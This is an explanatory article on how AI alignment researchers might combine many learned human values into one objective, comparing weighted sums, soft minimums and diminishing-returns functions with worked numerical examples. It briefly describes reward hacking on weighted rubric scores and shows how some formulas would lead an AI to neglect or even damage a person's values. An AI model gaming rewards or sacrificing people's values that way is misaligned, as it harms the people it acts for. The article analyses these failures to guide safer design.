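# Soft minimums and diminishing returns for combining many learned human values

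## Why not simply add up everything people care about?

Soft minimums and diminishing-returns functions are mathematical rules for turning many scores into one. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want, have proposed using them to combine the many things a person cares about into a single ranking of outcomes. People want health, friends, interesting work, privacy and much else, and an AI acting for someone will eventually have to choose between a plan that is better for their health and one that is better for their friendships. The obvious way to compare the plans is to score each one on everything the person cares about and add up the scores, but a large enough gain in one thing can then outweigh the complete loss of another. Both kinds of function are meant to prevent that.

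A *variable* is a measurable feature of the world or of a person's life, such as hours of sleep or number of friends. A *learned value* is a function that scores outcomes on one thing people care about, such as being well rested. An AI system infers this function from human data, such as many choices between pairs of outcomes. The score for being well rested might rise steeply between four and seven hours of sleep, level off around eight and fall by fourteen, and it might also depend on noise or shift work. The AI's actions change the variables, but it scores outcomes using the learned values, and how those scores depend on the variables is a guess fitted to the situations the data covered.

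Recent work follows this pattern. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes learning one reward for each value and several "value systems", each a set of weights for a group of people with similar preferences. For language models, *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) starts from one reward function per human value and a composite function that merges them into a single objective. The AI tries to maximize the resulting score, called the *aggregate*.

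An AI can make some choices without combining values. A change that raises at least one value and lowers none is a *Pareto improvement*, and an AI can recommend it without knowing how much friendship a gain in health is worth. Once those improvements run out, the remaining outcomes are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that raising one value requires lowering another. Choosing among them requires some rate of exchange between values.

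In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI safety researcher also argues that without a utility function, a single numerical score over outcomes, a person's choices depend on the order in which options turn up. They might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then cherry pie for maple pie, and end up with whatever the offers happen to lead to, so their preferences can drift. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility representations neglect the possibility that values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit exists for, say, friendship and honesty. That is a fair worry about every aggregate, including soft minimums, and a cleverer formula does not remove it. Still, any AI that acts will trade values off somehow, and an explicit formula at least lets people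 see the rate at which it does so.

### Twelve units of effort

The simplest aggregate is the *weighted sum*. It multiplies each learned value by a fixed weight and adds the results:

A = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

The weights in a weighted sum act as fixed exchange rates between values. If health has weight 2 and friendship weight 1, a point of health is worth two points of friendship whether the person has thirty friends or none. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that learn to pursue several objectives at once, observes that most reinforcement-learning methods that merge objectives use weighted sums for their simplicity.

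Suppose an AI has 12 units of effort to divide among three learned values on someone's behalf. Each unit raises health by 3 points, friendship by 2 or learning by 1, and all three start at zero. Splitting the effort evenly, four units each, gives (12, 8, 4), a total of 24. Putting it all into health gives (36, 0, 0), a total of 36. With equal weights, this is the highest possible total, because moving a unit from health to friendship always loses 3 points and gains 2, however many units health already has. An AI that maximises the sum therefore leaves the person with no friends and nothing learned.

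One might hope to fix this by choosing better weights.

| Weights (health, friendship, learning) | Gain in the sum per unit of effort | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | (36, 0, 0) |
| 1, 1.4, 1 | 3, 2.8, 1 | (36, 0, 0) |
| 1, 1.6, 1 | 3, 3.2, 1 | (0, 24, 0) |
| 1, 1, 4 | 3, 2, 4 | (0, 0, 12) |
| 2, 3, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | every division ties |

Raising the weight on friendship doesn't change the optimum until the weight passes 1.5, when the whole budget shifts to friendship at once. At the exact ratio 2 : 3 : 6, balanced and lopsided divisions all tie for best, so the AI has no reason to prefer balance.

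Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, prove that for almost every choice of positive weights, all the solutions that optimise the weighted sum match one another on every objective. "Almost every" means that the exceptional weights take up zero volume among all possible weights. With only two objectives, the exceptional ratios are at most countable. The proof needs no assumptions about the shape of the options. We should therefore not expect learned weights to produce a tie like the one in the last row.

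The single winning point falls in a corner because the example assumes that the twelfth unit of effort adds as much health as the first, not because of the theorem. Returns often shrink instead, as when the tenth hour of exercise in a week does less good than the first. The best attainable combinations of values then form a frontier that bulges outwards, and a weighted sum can select a mixture. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on structural design, states the standard result that if the attainable set is convex in the right sense, some set of weights will select any given Pareto-optimal outcome. A defender of the weighted sum can therefore fairly object that the 12-unit example was set up to produce a bad result.

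A weighted sum can miss balanced compromises when the frontier of possible trade-offs bends inwards. This can happen when specialising works better than dividing effort. For example, an hour of violin practice may be worth more to someone who already plays every day than to someone who plays twice a year. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) tested a weighted sum on a frontier of this sort. A balanced compromise was available, with both criteria at about 0.56, but changing the weights only switched the answer between the two endpoints, because no weights select the middle. Three other formulas reached the region in between.

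Pareto optimality does not stop an AI that maximises the sum from giving up a value entirely, either. The outcome (36, 0, 0) is Pareto optimal, because friendship can rise only if health falls. Every optimum of a sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* also states. An AI that maximises the sum therefore never misses a chance to raise one value without lowering another, which is a merit.

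All this assumes that the learned values are right, and they will not be. The *Goodhart effect*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the loss that occurs when hard optimisation of an imperfect measure pulls it away from what it was meant to measure. Weighted sums are very vulnerable to it. Suppose the AI has learned that a unit of effort on health brings 3 points, when it really brings 1. Because of this error, the AI puts all the effort into health, and the person gets 12 real points of health when the same effort would have brought 24 points of friendship.

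Developers already do something close to this when they train language models. They often grade a model's answers against a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard reward as a normalised weighted sum of the criteria met. Suppose a medical question has one critical criterion, "names the dangerous drug interaction", with weight 5, and five easy ones about tone and layout with weight 2 each. An answer that misses the interaction but meets every other criterion scores 10 out of 15, while an answer that names the interaction and meets two of the easy criteria scores 9. A model that learns to make up for critical failures with easy points is reward hacking, which means it earns a high reward without doing what the reward was for.

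*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) blocks this manoeuvre with a gate that sets the reward to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only 0.5 to 1 on two or more of them. A gate suits a checklist, where someone can mark the essential items in advance. It is less clear who would set the pass mark for a value like friendship. A gate also gives no credit for improvements that stay below the pass mark.

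### Armstrong's exception

Adding can still be reasonable. Armstrong, who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, accepts it for some of his own values. He cares about reducing poverty and existential risk, the risk of catastrophes that could end humanity or ruin its future. He is content to weight these two goals, add them and maximise the total. He doesn't mind if that means working only on existential risk or only on poverty, because he would be working where his effort makes the most difference.

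He also values being generous and reading interesting books. These too compete for his time, but here he would object if a sum led him to give up either one for good. He would prefer something like a smooth minimum (*smoothmin*), a smooth approximation to the lower of the two scores (the formula is in the next section). He would want the weights set so that over longer periods he very probably does some of both.

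Armstrong's explanation is that the two pairs are different kinds of preference. Wanting poverty to fall is a preference about the world, while wanting to be a generous person, or a reader, is a preference about one's own identity. A person may have both kinds about the same subject, such as wanting to understand black holes and separately wanting someone, no matter who, to understand them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, his examples are wanting GDP to go up and wanting to believe only the truth. He says there that identity preferences tend to be more fragile, so by default he would add the preferences about the world and combine those about identity more smoothly, "so that you don't lose too much on any of them".

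The intuition about reading and generosity is convincing, but the distinction between preferences about the world and preferences about one's own identity is less clear. One donor can comfortably ignore poverty partly because many other people are working on it, whereas nobody else can do Armstrong's reading for him. If an AI that controlled a large share of the world's resources put everything into reducing existential risk, poverty would go unaddressed. So the case for adding may depend as much on how little the chooser controls as on the kind of preference, and a powerful AI might need safeguards against sacrificing preferences about the world too.

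The distinction is part of Armstrong's 2019 research agenda for building one utility function from a single person's preferences. *Combining individual preference utility functions* treats merging different people's utility functions as a separate problem, where the obvious first step is again a weighted sum. The agenda starts from *partial preferences*, small judgements inside a person's mental model of a situation, such as preferring to see a film with a friend over seeing it alone. The AI groups similar judgements and generalises each group until it can rank all outcomes by that one criterion. It then normalises the results to a common scale, weights them by how strongly the person feels, and adds them. Smoothmin is an option for identity preferences, and the person's own views about how to weigh their preferences can override the defaults.

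The default remedy for contradictions between preferences is a weighted sum, which Armstrong expects to produce compromises. He argues that people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. For example, an altruist with violent urges can do charity work and play aggressive online games.

Adding scores does sometimes produce a compromise. In one of his toy cases, a hundred people are judged by two preferences. By one, more smiling is always better, and by the other, smiling turns creepy once more than 94 people smile. After normalisation, with equal weights, each smile beyond the 94th adds 0.02 to the sum and subtracts about 4.8, so the best world has exactly 94 people smiling. But the compromise disappears when he reverses both preferences, so that smiles are bad and only near-universal smiling is good. The best world then has nobody smiling until the preference for near-universal smiling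 gets about 1.9 times the weight of the other, and after that it has everybody smiling. The results differ because the scores curve differently. In the first case smiling brings gains up to a point and then losses, while in the second the rewards begin only near the extreme.

That is awkward for Armstrong's plan, because he says the most obvious route to disaster is giving some preferences too much priority. He also hopes that small errors in the weights will not matter much. He told the Future of Life Institute that moving someone from a 50/50 mix of two moral theories to 45/55 may change the outcome a great deal but should not turn a good outcome into a disaster. In the 12-unit example, with learning left out, shifting the weights on health and friendship from 41/59 to 39/61 takes the person from all health and no friends to the reverse. He would reply that a full set of preferences includes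 some against a friendless life. That may be true, but if those preferences are further terms in a sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh them.

*Relative exchange rate between preferences* treats the choice of formula as provisional. Armstrong writes that the ideal is to copy how people trade off their preferences at different levels of fulfilment and in different situations, and that these rates need not be constant. For example, a person will give up more health for a first friend than for a thirtieth. He adds that a smoothmin can be seen as strong diminishing returns to any one preference, so the two main remedies are closely related. A soft minimum scores an outcome mainly by its worst-served value and gives the higher ones less influence. A concave sum still adds the values, but first passes each through a function whose gains shrink as the value rises, so a point of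 friendship counts for more when friendship is low.

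## How do soft minimums and diminishing returns divide effort among values?

Moral philosophy has an older version of the idea that exchange rates between values can vary. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* mentions Brian Barry's suggestion that we could use indifference curves to model trade-offs between principles such as equity and efficiency, as economists do for trade-offs between grapes and potatoes.

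An indifference curve joins all the outcomes that get the same score. On a chart with health on one axis and friendship on the other, a weighted sum produces parallel straight lines, because the exchange rate between health and friendship is the same everywhere. A hard minimum, which scores an outcome by its lowest value alone, produces right-angled corners, because at (5, 5) extra health adds nothing unless friendship rises too. Most of the formulas below produce curves between these two shapes.

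A value's *marginal pull* is how fast the aggregate rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. The ratio of two values' marginal pulls is the exchange rate between them at the current levels. The AI multiplies each value's marginal pull by the points that a unit of effort would add to that value, and puts its next bit of effort where the product is largest.

### From the lowest score to a smooth one

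Suppose that n learned values give an outcome the scores u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. The *hard minimum* is

A = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this objective MaxMin and note that it could provide worst-case guarantees. The lowest value has a pull of 1 and every other value has a pull of 0. The outcomes (5, 50, 50) and (5, 5, 5) therefore score the same, so an AI has no reason to prefer the first. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, describe the same weakness in city planning. If planners place supermarkets to shorten the longest journey anyone has to make, nobody ends up excessively far from a shop, but the plan may serve most residents poorly.

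The hard minimum also has a kink where a different value becomes the lowest, because the objective's slope with respect to that value jumps from 0 to 1. This jump makes learning harder for the many algorithms that improve an AI's policy, its strategy for acting, by following the slope. Skalse and Abate expect that such an algorithm could pursue any differentiable objective, meaning one with no kinks or breaks.

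A standard way to round off the kink is the *log-sum-exp* soft minimum:

S = −(1/β) ln( exp(−βu₁) + exp(−βu₂) + … + exp(−βuₙ) )

The sharpness β is positive. Because exp(−βu) shrinks quickly as u rises, the lowest scores contribute most of the sum. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −β returns the sum to the scale of the original scores. For the outcome (12, 8, 4) with β = 1, the three exponentials are about 0.000006, 0.0003 and 0.0183. The last is nearly the whole sum, so S is about 3.98, just under the lowest score.

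With β = 0.1 the same outcome gets −3.5, which looks absurd for a "minimum" of three positive numbers. The reason is that S can fall below the lowest score by as much as ln(n)/β. To see why, call the lowest score m. The sum of exponentials is at least exp(−βm), its largest term, and at most n times that. Taking logarithms gives

m − ln(n)/β ≤ S ≤ m

For three values, the gap is at most 1.1 points when β = 1 and at most 11 points when β = 0.1. It widens as the number of values grows.

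Dividing the sum by n before taking the logarithm removes the oddity. This adds the constant ln(n)/β to every combined score, so the ranking stays the same, and the result lies between the lowest individual score and the average. For (12, 8, 4) with β = 0.1, it is 7.5. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, study this version under the name "mellowmax", mostly as a soft maximum, though a negative parameter makes it a soft minimum. They prove that it approaches the average as the parameter goes to zero, the maximum as it goes to infinity, and the minimum as it goes to minus infinity.

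Research on environmental justice uses the same formula under another name, the Kolm–Pollak equally-distributed equivalent. Horton and colleagues explain that it gives the distance to a shop that, if every resident had to travel it, would be as good as the actual unequal distances. Because distance is a burden, the formula here gives more weight to the largest number instead of the smallest. In one of their examples, three residents live at distance 0 and the fourth at distance 400, an average of 100. The score is 143 under mild aversion to inequality, 191 when the aversion doubles, and about 389 when it is fifty times as strong.

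The marginal pull of a value under log-sum-exp has a simple form:

sᵢ = exp(−βuᵢ) / ( exp(−βu₁) + … + exp(−βuₙ) )

These pulls are shares that add up to 1. For each point that one value scores above another, its pull relative to the other's is divided by exp(β), which is 2.7 when β = 1 and 1.1 when β = 0.1. Every pull is positive, so every Pareto improvement raises the score, even if only slightly.

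Asadi and Littman also prove that the formula is a *non-expansion*, meaning that its output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. So if each of an AI's learned values is wrong by at most half a point, the aggregate is also wrong by at most half a point. The AI may still choose the wrong outcome because of that error.

### Adding up shrinking gains

Written out, with f for the function whose gains shrink, a concave sum is

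A = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

The best-known choice is the natural logarithm. The pull of a value is then 1/uᵢ, so a value with a score of 2 pulls four times as hard as one with a score of 8. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, maximising the sum of the logs is the same as maximising the product of the scores. This only works if all the scores are positive.

Logarithms belong to a larger family, the *power means*:

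Mₚ = ( (u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes exactly as the sum of logs does. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the hard minimum. The pull towards each value is proportional to uᵢ raised to the power p − 1, so a smaller p puts more weight on the worst-served value.

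Economists use the same functions to describe people who dislike risk, and Skalse and Abate list three. Their isoelastic function, (c^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), gives a concave sum that ranks outcomes in the same order as the power mean with p = 1 − α. Their quadratic function, c − αc², falls once c exceeds 1/(2α), so it makes sense only below that point. The exponential function should be 1 − exp(−αc), but the paper prints it without the minus sign, which would make utility fall as c rises.

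The exponential function is *bounded*, staying below 1 however far c rises. With α = 1, a value at 5 has contributed 99.3% of its limit. Logarithms and square roots are unbounded, so a large enough gain in one value can add any amount.

Adding up bounded exponentials also turns out to be log-sum-exp in another form. The sum of 1 − exp(−βuᵢ) over all the values is n minus the sum of the exponentials. The soft minimum S rises exactly when that same sum of exponentials falls. So for outcomes that are certain, an AI maximising the log-sum-exp soft minimum and an AI maximising

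−exp(−βu₁) − exp(−βu₂) − … − exp(−βuₙ)

always make the same choice. (When outcomes are uncertain and the AI averages over them, the two can disagree.) Armstrong's remark that a smoothmin amounts to strong diminishing returns is therefore literally true of this formula.

Horton and colleagues use the equivalence to make large planning problems solvable. They replace the logarithm, which combines all the residents in one expression, with a plain sum that has a separate term for each group of residents and that standard software can handle. They report solving instances as large as New York City, with over 200 million yes-or-no variables.

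Asadi and Littman describe their operator as a quasi-arithmetic mean, which applies a function to each number, averages the results and then applies the inverse function. A logarithm gives the geometric mean, a power gives a power mean, and −exp(−βu) gives the averaged soft minimum. The exchange rate depends on the difference between two scores under log-sum-exp, but on their ratio under a power mean.

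Suppose a person scores 8 on health and 2 on friendship. The table shows how much health an AI would give up, at the margin, to gain one point of friendship.

| Rule | What the AI maximises | Health worth giving up per point of friendship at (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Σ uᵢ | 1 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.1 | −10 ln Σ exp(−0.1uᵢ) | 1.8 |
| Sum of square roots (p = ½) | Σ √uᵢ | 2 |
| Sum of shifted logs | Σ ln(1 + uᵢ) | 3 |
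| Sum of logs | Σ ln uᵢ | 4 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | n / Σ(1/uᵢ) | 16 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | −ln Σ exp(−uᵢ) | 403 |
| Hard minimum | min uᵢ | no limit |

The two soft minimums are near opposite ends of the table, so "use a soft minimum" is an incomplete instruction without a value for β. The right β depends on how large a point is.

### The twelve units again

In the 12-unit example, a unit of effort adds 3 points of health, 2 of friendship or 1 of learning. At the best division, a little more effort must do equally well wherever it goes, provided every value receives some. For the sum of logs this means

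3/u₁ = 2/u₂ = 1/u₃

so health must be three times learning and friendship twice learning. The only affordable outcome with those ratios is (12, 8, 4), which takes four units of effort each.

For log-sum-exp, the condition is 3exp(−βu₁) = 2exp(−βu₂) = exp(−βu₃), so health must exceed learning by ln(3)/β and friendship must exceed learning by ln(2)/β. With β = 1, those leads are 1.10 and 0.69 points, and the budget u₁/3 + u₂/2 + u₃ = 12 puts learning at 6.2. With β = 0.1, the leads are ten times as large and learning falls to 2.7.

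The one change in the last column of the next table is that a unit of effort raises learning by only 0.1 points, as it might for someone recovering from a brain injury.

| Rule | Best outcome (health, friendship, learning) | Best outcome when learning is ten times harder |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | (36, 0, 0) | (36, 0, 0) |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.03 | (22.5, 9.0, 0) | (22.5, 9.0, 0) |
| Sum of square roots | (18, 8, 2) | (21.2, 9.4, 0.02) |
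| Soft minimum, β = 0.1 | (13.6, 9.6, 2.7) | (16.8, 12.8, 0) |
| Sum of shifted logs | (12.8, 8.2, 3.6) | (18.3, 11.8, 0) |
| Sum of logs | (12, 8, 4) | (12, 8, 0.4) |
| Harmonic mean | (9.1, 7.4, 5.3) | (4.7, 3.8, 0.9) |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | (7.3, 6.8, 6.2) | (4.3, 3.9, 0.9) |
| Hard minimum | (6.5, 6.5, 6.5) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

A soft minimum doesn't by itself stop an AI from neglecting some of a person's values. In the original example, learning gets no effort once β drops below about 0.059, and below about 0.011 the AI puts all its effort into health, just as it would under the plain sum. Someone who knows only that an AI uses a soft minimum therefore can't tell much about whether it will look after all of their values.

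The bottom row shows the opposite problem. When learning is hard, an AI maximising the hard minimum spends 11.1 of its 12 units of effort on learning and leaves the person with 1.1 points on each value, which few people would want. Maximising the sum of logs avoids both extremes here, because it means spending the same effort on each value no matter how productive that effort is. That is sometimes sensible but a little strange, since the AI doesn't change its allocation at all when learning becomes ten times harder.

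Changing a weight has much less effect under both remedies than under a weighted sum, so small errors in the learned weights do less damage. Under a weighted sum, a small change could shift the whole budget. If the AI instead maximises a sum of logs and doubles the weight on health, health gets six units of effort and the others get three each, for an outcome of (18, 6, 3). In a soft minimum with β = 1, where the weight multiplies the exponential, doubling the weight on health widens its lead over each of the other values by ln 2, or 0.69 points.

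Duplicating a value acts like giving it more weight. Suppose the AI has learned ten slightly different versions of "being healthy" and counts each as a separate value. Under the sum of logs, ten of the twelve units now go to health and the outcome is (30, 2, 1). Under the soft minimum with β = 1, the outcome is (9.1, 6.4, 5.7). The outcome under the hard minimum doesn't change, because ten copies of a score have the same lowest value as one copy.

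### Armstrong's weighted average

The formula that Armstrong offered for generosity and reading is not log-sum-exp. It is an average of the two values in which the lower one gets more weight:

M = λ₁s₁u₁ + λ₂s₂u₂

The shares s₁ and s₂ are the ones defined above with β = 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ express how much the person cares about each value. Skalse and Abate's Soft MaxMin uses the same kind of average for any number of rewards, without the λs but with a sharpness parameter. For two rewards and a sharpness of 1, it is Armstrong's formula with both λs equal to 1.

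In that equal-weight case the average looks harmless. It always lies between the lowest and the highest score, and it stays close to the lowest when the gap is large. But raising a value now does two things. It raises one of the numbers in the average, and it also reduces the share that this number gets. Differentiating the formula gives the combined effect:

marginal pull of uᵢ = sᵢ(1 − (uᵢ − M))

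Once a value is more than one point above the aggregate score, raising it further lowers that score. The outcome (1, 2) scores 1.27, while (1, 3) scores 1.24 and (1, 10) scores 1.001. The score can fall even when both values improve. Going from (1, 2) to (1.02, 3) lowers it from 1.27 to 1.26.

If someone's health is at 1, their friendships are at 3, and an AI can't improve their health, it can still raise its score under Skalse and Abate's Soft MaxMin by damaging the friendships until they fall to about 2.3. A weighted sum with positive weights would never favor this. Skalse and Abate write that a reasonable multi-objective goal would presumably prefer Pareto improvements. Soft MaxMin doesn't always do so, though they present it in an appendix as only one illustration of how to smooth an objective. With sharpness α, lowering a value raises the aggregate score whenever that value is more than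 1/α above it, so a smaller α raises this threshold but doesn't remove the problem.

This fault is easy to miss in tests. In the 12-unit example, the weighted average gives a reasonable answer of (6.9, 6.7, 6.4). The AI starts from zero and never has a reason to push any value a full point above the aggregate. The fault causes trouble when a value is already high before the AI acts, as is normal in people's lives.

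Unequal λs make things worse. Suppose generosity has λ = 2, reading has λ = 1, and both stand at 5, for a score of 7.5. If generosity rises to 6, the score drops to 6.9, because the increase moves weight to reading, whose term counts only half as much. A person who tells the AI that generosity matters more has therefore given it a reason to reduce their generosity.

There is a simple repair, which is to put the weights inside a log-sum-exp:

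−ln( λ₁exp(−u₁) + λ₂exp(−u₂) )

This always rises when either value rises, and a larger λ makes the AI attend to that value more. Armstrong suggested his formula only as a rough example, and his case for a smoothmin doesn't depend on it.

Asadi and Littman found a related defect when they compared the two kinds of formula as soft maximums in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. They call the weighted average the Boltzmann operator. They built a problem with two states and two actions, and ran SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, using the Boltzmann operator's exponential weights to choose actions. The algorithm's estimates never settled, but kept moving between two different self-consistent sets. With mellowmax at the same parameter setting, there was only one such set, and the updates moved quickly towards it.

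Their experiment concerns estimates of future reward, but the weighted average has the same weakness when applied to human values. It is not a non-expansion, so it can magnify errors in its inputs. Suppose one value is at 0 and 1,000 others are at 6.9. If the AI overestimates the first by 0.1 and underestimates each of the others by 0.1, the weighted average with sharpness 1 moves by 0.33, while the log-sum-exp soft minimum moves by at most 0.1.

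### Can one value still go to nothing?

People often replace ln(u) with ln(1 + u), because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and computers handle that badly. This also removes most of the protection against giving up one value entirely to get more of another. Under ln(1 + u), the outcome (10, 0) scores ln 11, or 2.40, while (2, 2) scores 2 ln 3, or 2.20. An AI maximising this sum would choose ten points of health and no friends over two points of each. Under plain logarithms, (10, 0) scores minus infinity and loses to any outcome in which both values are positive.

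The slope of each function at zero explains part of the difference. For ln(u) the slope is 1/u, which grows without limit as u approaches zero. A small enough first amount of effort on a neglected value therefore raises the score by more than the same amount would elsewhere, however unproductive that effort is. For ln(1 + u) the slope at zero is exactly 1, so the AI ignores the value if effort is productive enough elsewhere. This is why, in the table, the AI put no effort into learning under the shifted logs when learning became hard. Log-sum-exp also has a finite slope at zero, which is why a low β led to the same result.

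An unbounded pull is not enough to protect every value, though. The pull of √u also grows without limit near zero, and in the table the sum of square roots never left any value at exactly zero. But that sum ranks (10, 0) above (2, 2), because √10 is 3.16 and 2√2 is 2.83. The unbounded pull helps only if the AI can shift effort in small amounts. If it has to choose between two whole packages, such as two jobs in different cities, the square root lets a big gain in one value make up for the loss of another. To rule that out, the combined score has to fall to its lowest possible level whenever any value is at zero, as it does with logarithms and with power means with p at or below 0.

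Making zero intolerable is a problem when a value can't rise above zero. For example, if an illness has put one value at zero for good, every available option scores minus infinity, and the AI can't use the sum of logs to tell which one is better.

The guarantee also doesn't cover values just above zero. Suppose one value falls from 1 to 0.001, which for practical purposes is a total loss. The sum of logs drops by 6.9. If another value rises from 7 to 9, the sum gains 0.25, so 28 such gains outweigh the loss. A single value could also outweigh it by rising from 7 to a little over 7,000.

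Log-sum-exp does much more to prevent a single large gain in one value from making up for a loss in another. With β = 1, when a value falls from 1 to 0, the sum of exponentials that the AI is trying to reduce grows by 0.63. Raising another value from u can reduce that sum by at most exp(−u), no matter how far it rises. So with only two values, no gain in the second can make up for the loss in the first unless the second began below 0.46.

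Many small gains can still outweigh a large loss to one value. If one value falls from 1 to 0 while 1,000 others rise from 7 to 9, the sum of exponentials falls from 0.37 + 0.91 = 1.28 to 1 + 0.12 = 1.12, so the AI accepts the trade. The person loses one thing they care about so that a thousand things already going well can go slightly better. The AI would refuse if fewer than 802 others made that gain. With fewer than 694 others, it would refuse however high they could rise.

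A thousand values is a plausible number, because Armstrong's agenda starts with a person's many small partial preferences. How far the AI groups them before combining them is a design choice. An AI that treats "time with my sister" and "time with my brother" as two values will accept different sacrifices from one that treats them as a single value called family. The hard minimum would rule out the trade in any case, because the lowest score would fall from 1 to 0.

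The soft minimum can fall below the lowest score by up to ln(n)/β, where n is the number of values. With 1,001 values and β = 1, this gap can reach 6.9 points, more than enough to hide the loss of a single point. Keeping the gap within one point would require a β of at least 6.9. To maintain the same protection as values are added, designers therefore need to raise β roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values.

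Even at β = 2, more than a million other values would have to rise from 7 to 9 to outweigh the loss in the thousand-value case. But a sharper minimum also makes the AI put more effort into values that are hard to improve. In the example where learning is ten times harder, raising β from 1 to 2 increases the effort spent on learning from 8.6 units to 9.9. Learning improves by 0.12 points, while health falls from 4.3 to 2.7 and friendship from 3.9 to 2.5.

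## What if the values are measured on different scales?

Twenty degrees Celsius is the same temperature as 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The two scales differ in their *unit* (the size of one step) and their *zero point* (the level that counts as zero). Scores for health and friendship also have units and zero points, which were assumed in the 12-unit example.

Suppose the designer records health in hundredths of a point, so that every health score becomes 100 times larger, or instead adds 5 to every learning score. Neither change affects the person's life. The table shows how much health, friendship and learning the AI would then produce in each case, converted back to the original scales.

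| Rule | Original scales | Health scores × 100 | Learning scores + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | (36, 0, 0) | (36, 0, 0) | (36, 0, 0) |
| Sum of square roots | (18, 8, 2) | (35.6, 0.2, 0.04) | (21.6, 9.6, 0) |
| Sum of logs | (12, 8, 4) | (12, 8, 4) | (17, 11.3, 0.67) |
| Harmonic mean | (9.1, 7.4, 5.3) | (1.2, 9.6, 6.8) | (12.9, 10.5, 2.4) |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | (7.3, 6.8, 6.2) | (0.13, 8.4, 7.7) | (10.0, 9.6, 3.9) |
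| Hard minimum | (6.5, 6.5, 6.5) | (0.08, 8.0, 8.0) | (9.3, 9.3, 4.3) |

In a weighted sum, measuring a value in smaller units makes its scores larger, which has the same effect as giving it a larger weight. The AI already favored health. With the health scores multiplied by 100, the weight on friendship would have to exceed 150, instead of 1.5, before the AI switched to friendship. If the designer had multiplied the learning scores by 100 instead, the AI would have put all its effort into learning.

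Inflating a value's scale helps that value under a sum but hurts it under a hard minimum. With the hard minimum, the AI aims for three equal numbers, which come out at about 8 each. Health is counted in hundredths of a point, so an 8 there is almost no health. The soft minimum gives nearly the same result.

Among the power means, scaling up a value's scores can raise or lower its influence, and the logarithm marks the point where the effect switches. Multiplying the health score by 100 multiplies its square root by 10, so health gains influence. The same change divides the score's reciprocal, which the harmonic mean uses, by 100, so health loses influence. With the logarithm, the ranking stays the same because ln(100u) = ln(u) + ln(100), so every outcome's total rises by the same amount.

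The effect of moving a zero point depends on how the scores are combined. In a weighted sum, adding 5 to the learning scores adds 5 to every total, so the AI's choice doesn't change. Under the sum of logs, learning now has a high score before the AI does anything, so the AI puts only two-thirds of a unit of effort into it. If the designer had added 6, the AI would have put in none. With the soft minimum at β = 1, adding 5 to a score has the same effect as dividing that value's weight by exp(5), or about 148.

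Whether the AI is making a mistake depends on where the 5 came from. If the person really started with 5 points of learning, spending more on the other two values makes sense. If the 5 is an accident of the scale, the person loses most of their learning for no reason. The numbers are identical in both cases, so the AI cannot tell them apart.

### Which aggregates survive which changes?

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences or interests into one ranking, has worked on this problem for decades. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proposed giving each person a numerical score in each possible situation, then asking which features of those scores are meaningful. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) review the research that followed in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. They note that the scores need not be utilities, and that the framework can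 be read as decision-making with several objectives. We can therefore replace each "person" in the framework with a "learned value".

The main tool is the *invariance axiom*, which requires outcomes to rank the same way under any two sets of scores that differ only in something meaningless, such as an arbitrary choice of unit. d'Aspremont and Gevers define separate axioms for changes of unit, changes of zero point and both together, and they say Kevin Roberts's 1980 work explains these transformations best.

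| What a designer may change without affecting the ranking | Aggregates that qualify |
|---|---|
| Each value's zero point, separately | Weighted sums only |
| Each value's unit, separately, if all scores are positive | Weighted sums of logs only |
| Each value's unit, separately, if scores can be negative | Ranking by one value alone |
| Each value's unit and zero point, separately | Ranking by one value alone |
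| One shared unit (all scores positive) | All the power means, including the plain average, and the hard minimum |
| One shared zero point | The weighted sum, the log-sum-exp soft minimum and the hard minimum, among others |

The first four rows also assume two further conditions. The ranking must be *continuous*, so that tiny changes in the scores cannot change it abruptly. It must also place one outcome above another if it is better on every value, which economists call *weak Pareto*.

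A short argument explains the first row. Suppose (12, 8) and (10, 11) rank equally on health and friendship. Subtracting 2 from each health score and adding 3 to each friendship score gives (10, 11) and (8, 14), which must also rank equally if zero points don't matter. The halfway outcome (11, 9.5) must tie as well. If it ranked above (12, 8), then subtracting 1 from both health scores and adding 1.5 to both friendship scores would put (10, 11) above (11, 9.5). That would also put (10, 11) above (12, 8), contradicting the original tie. Repeating the argument shows that every indifference curve is a straight line with the same slope, so the values must be combined as a weighted sum.

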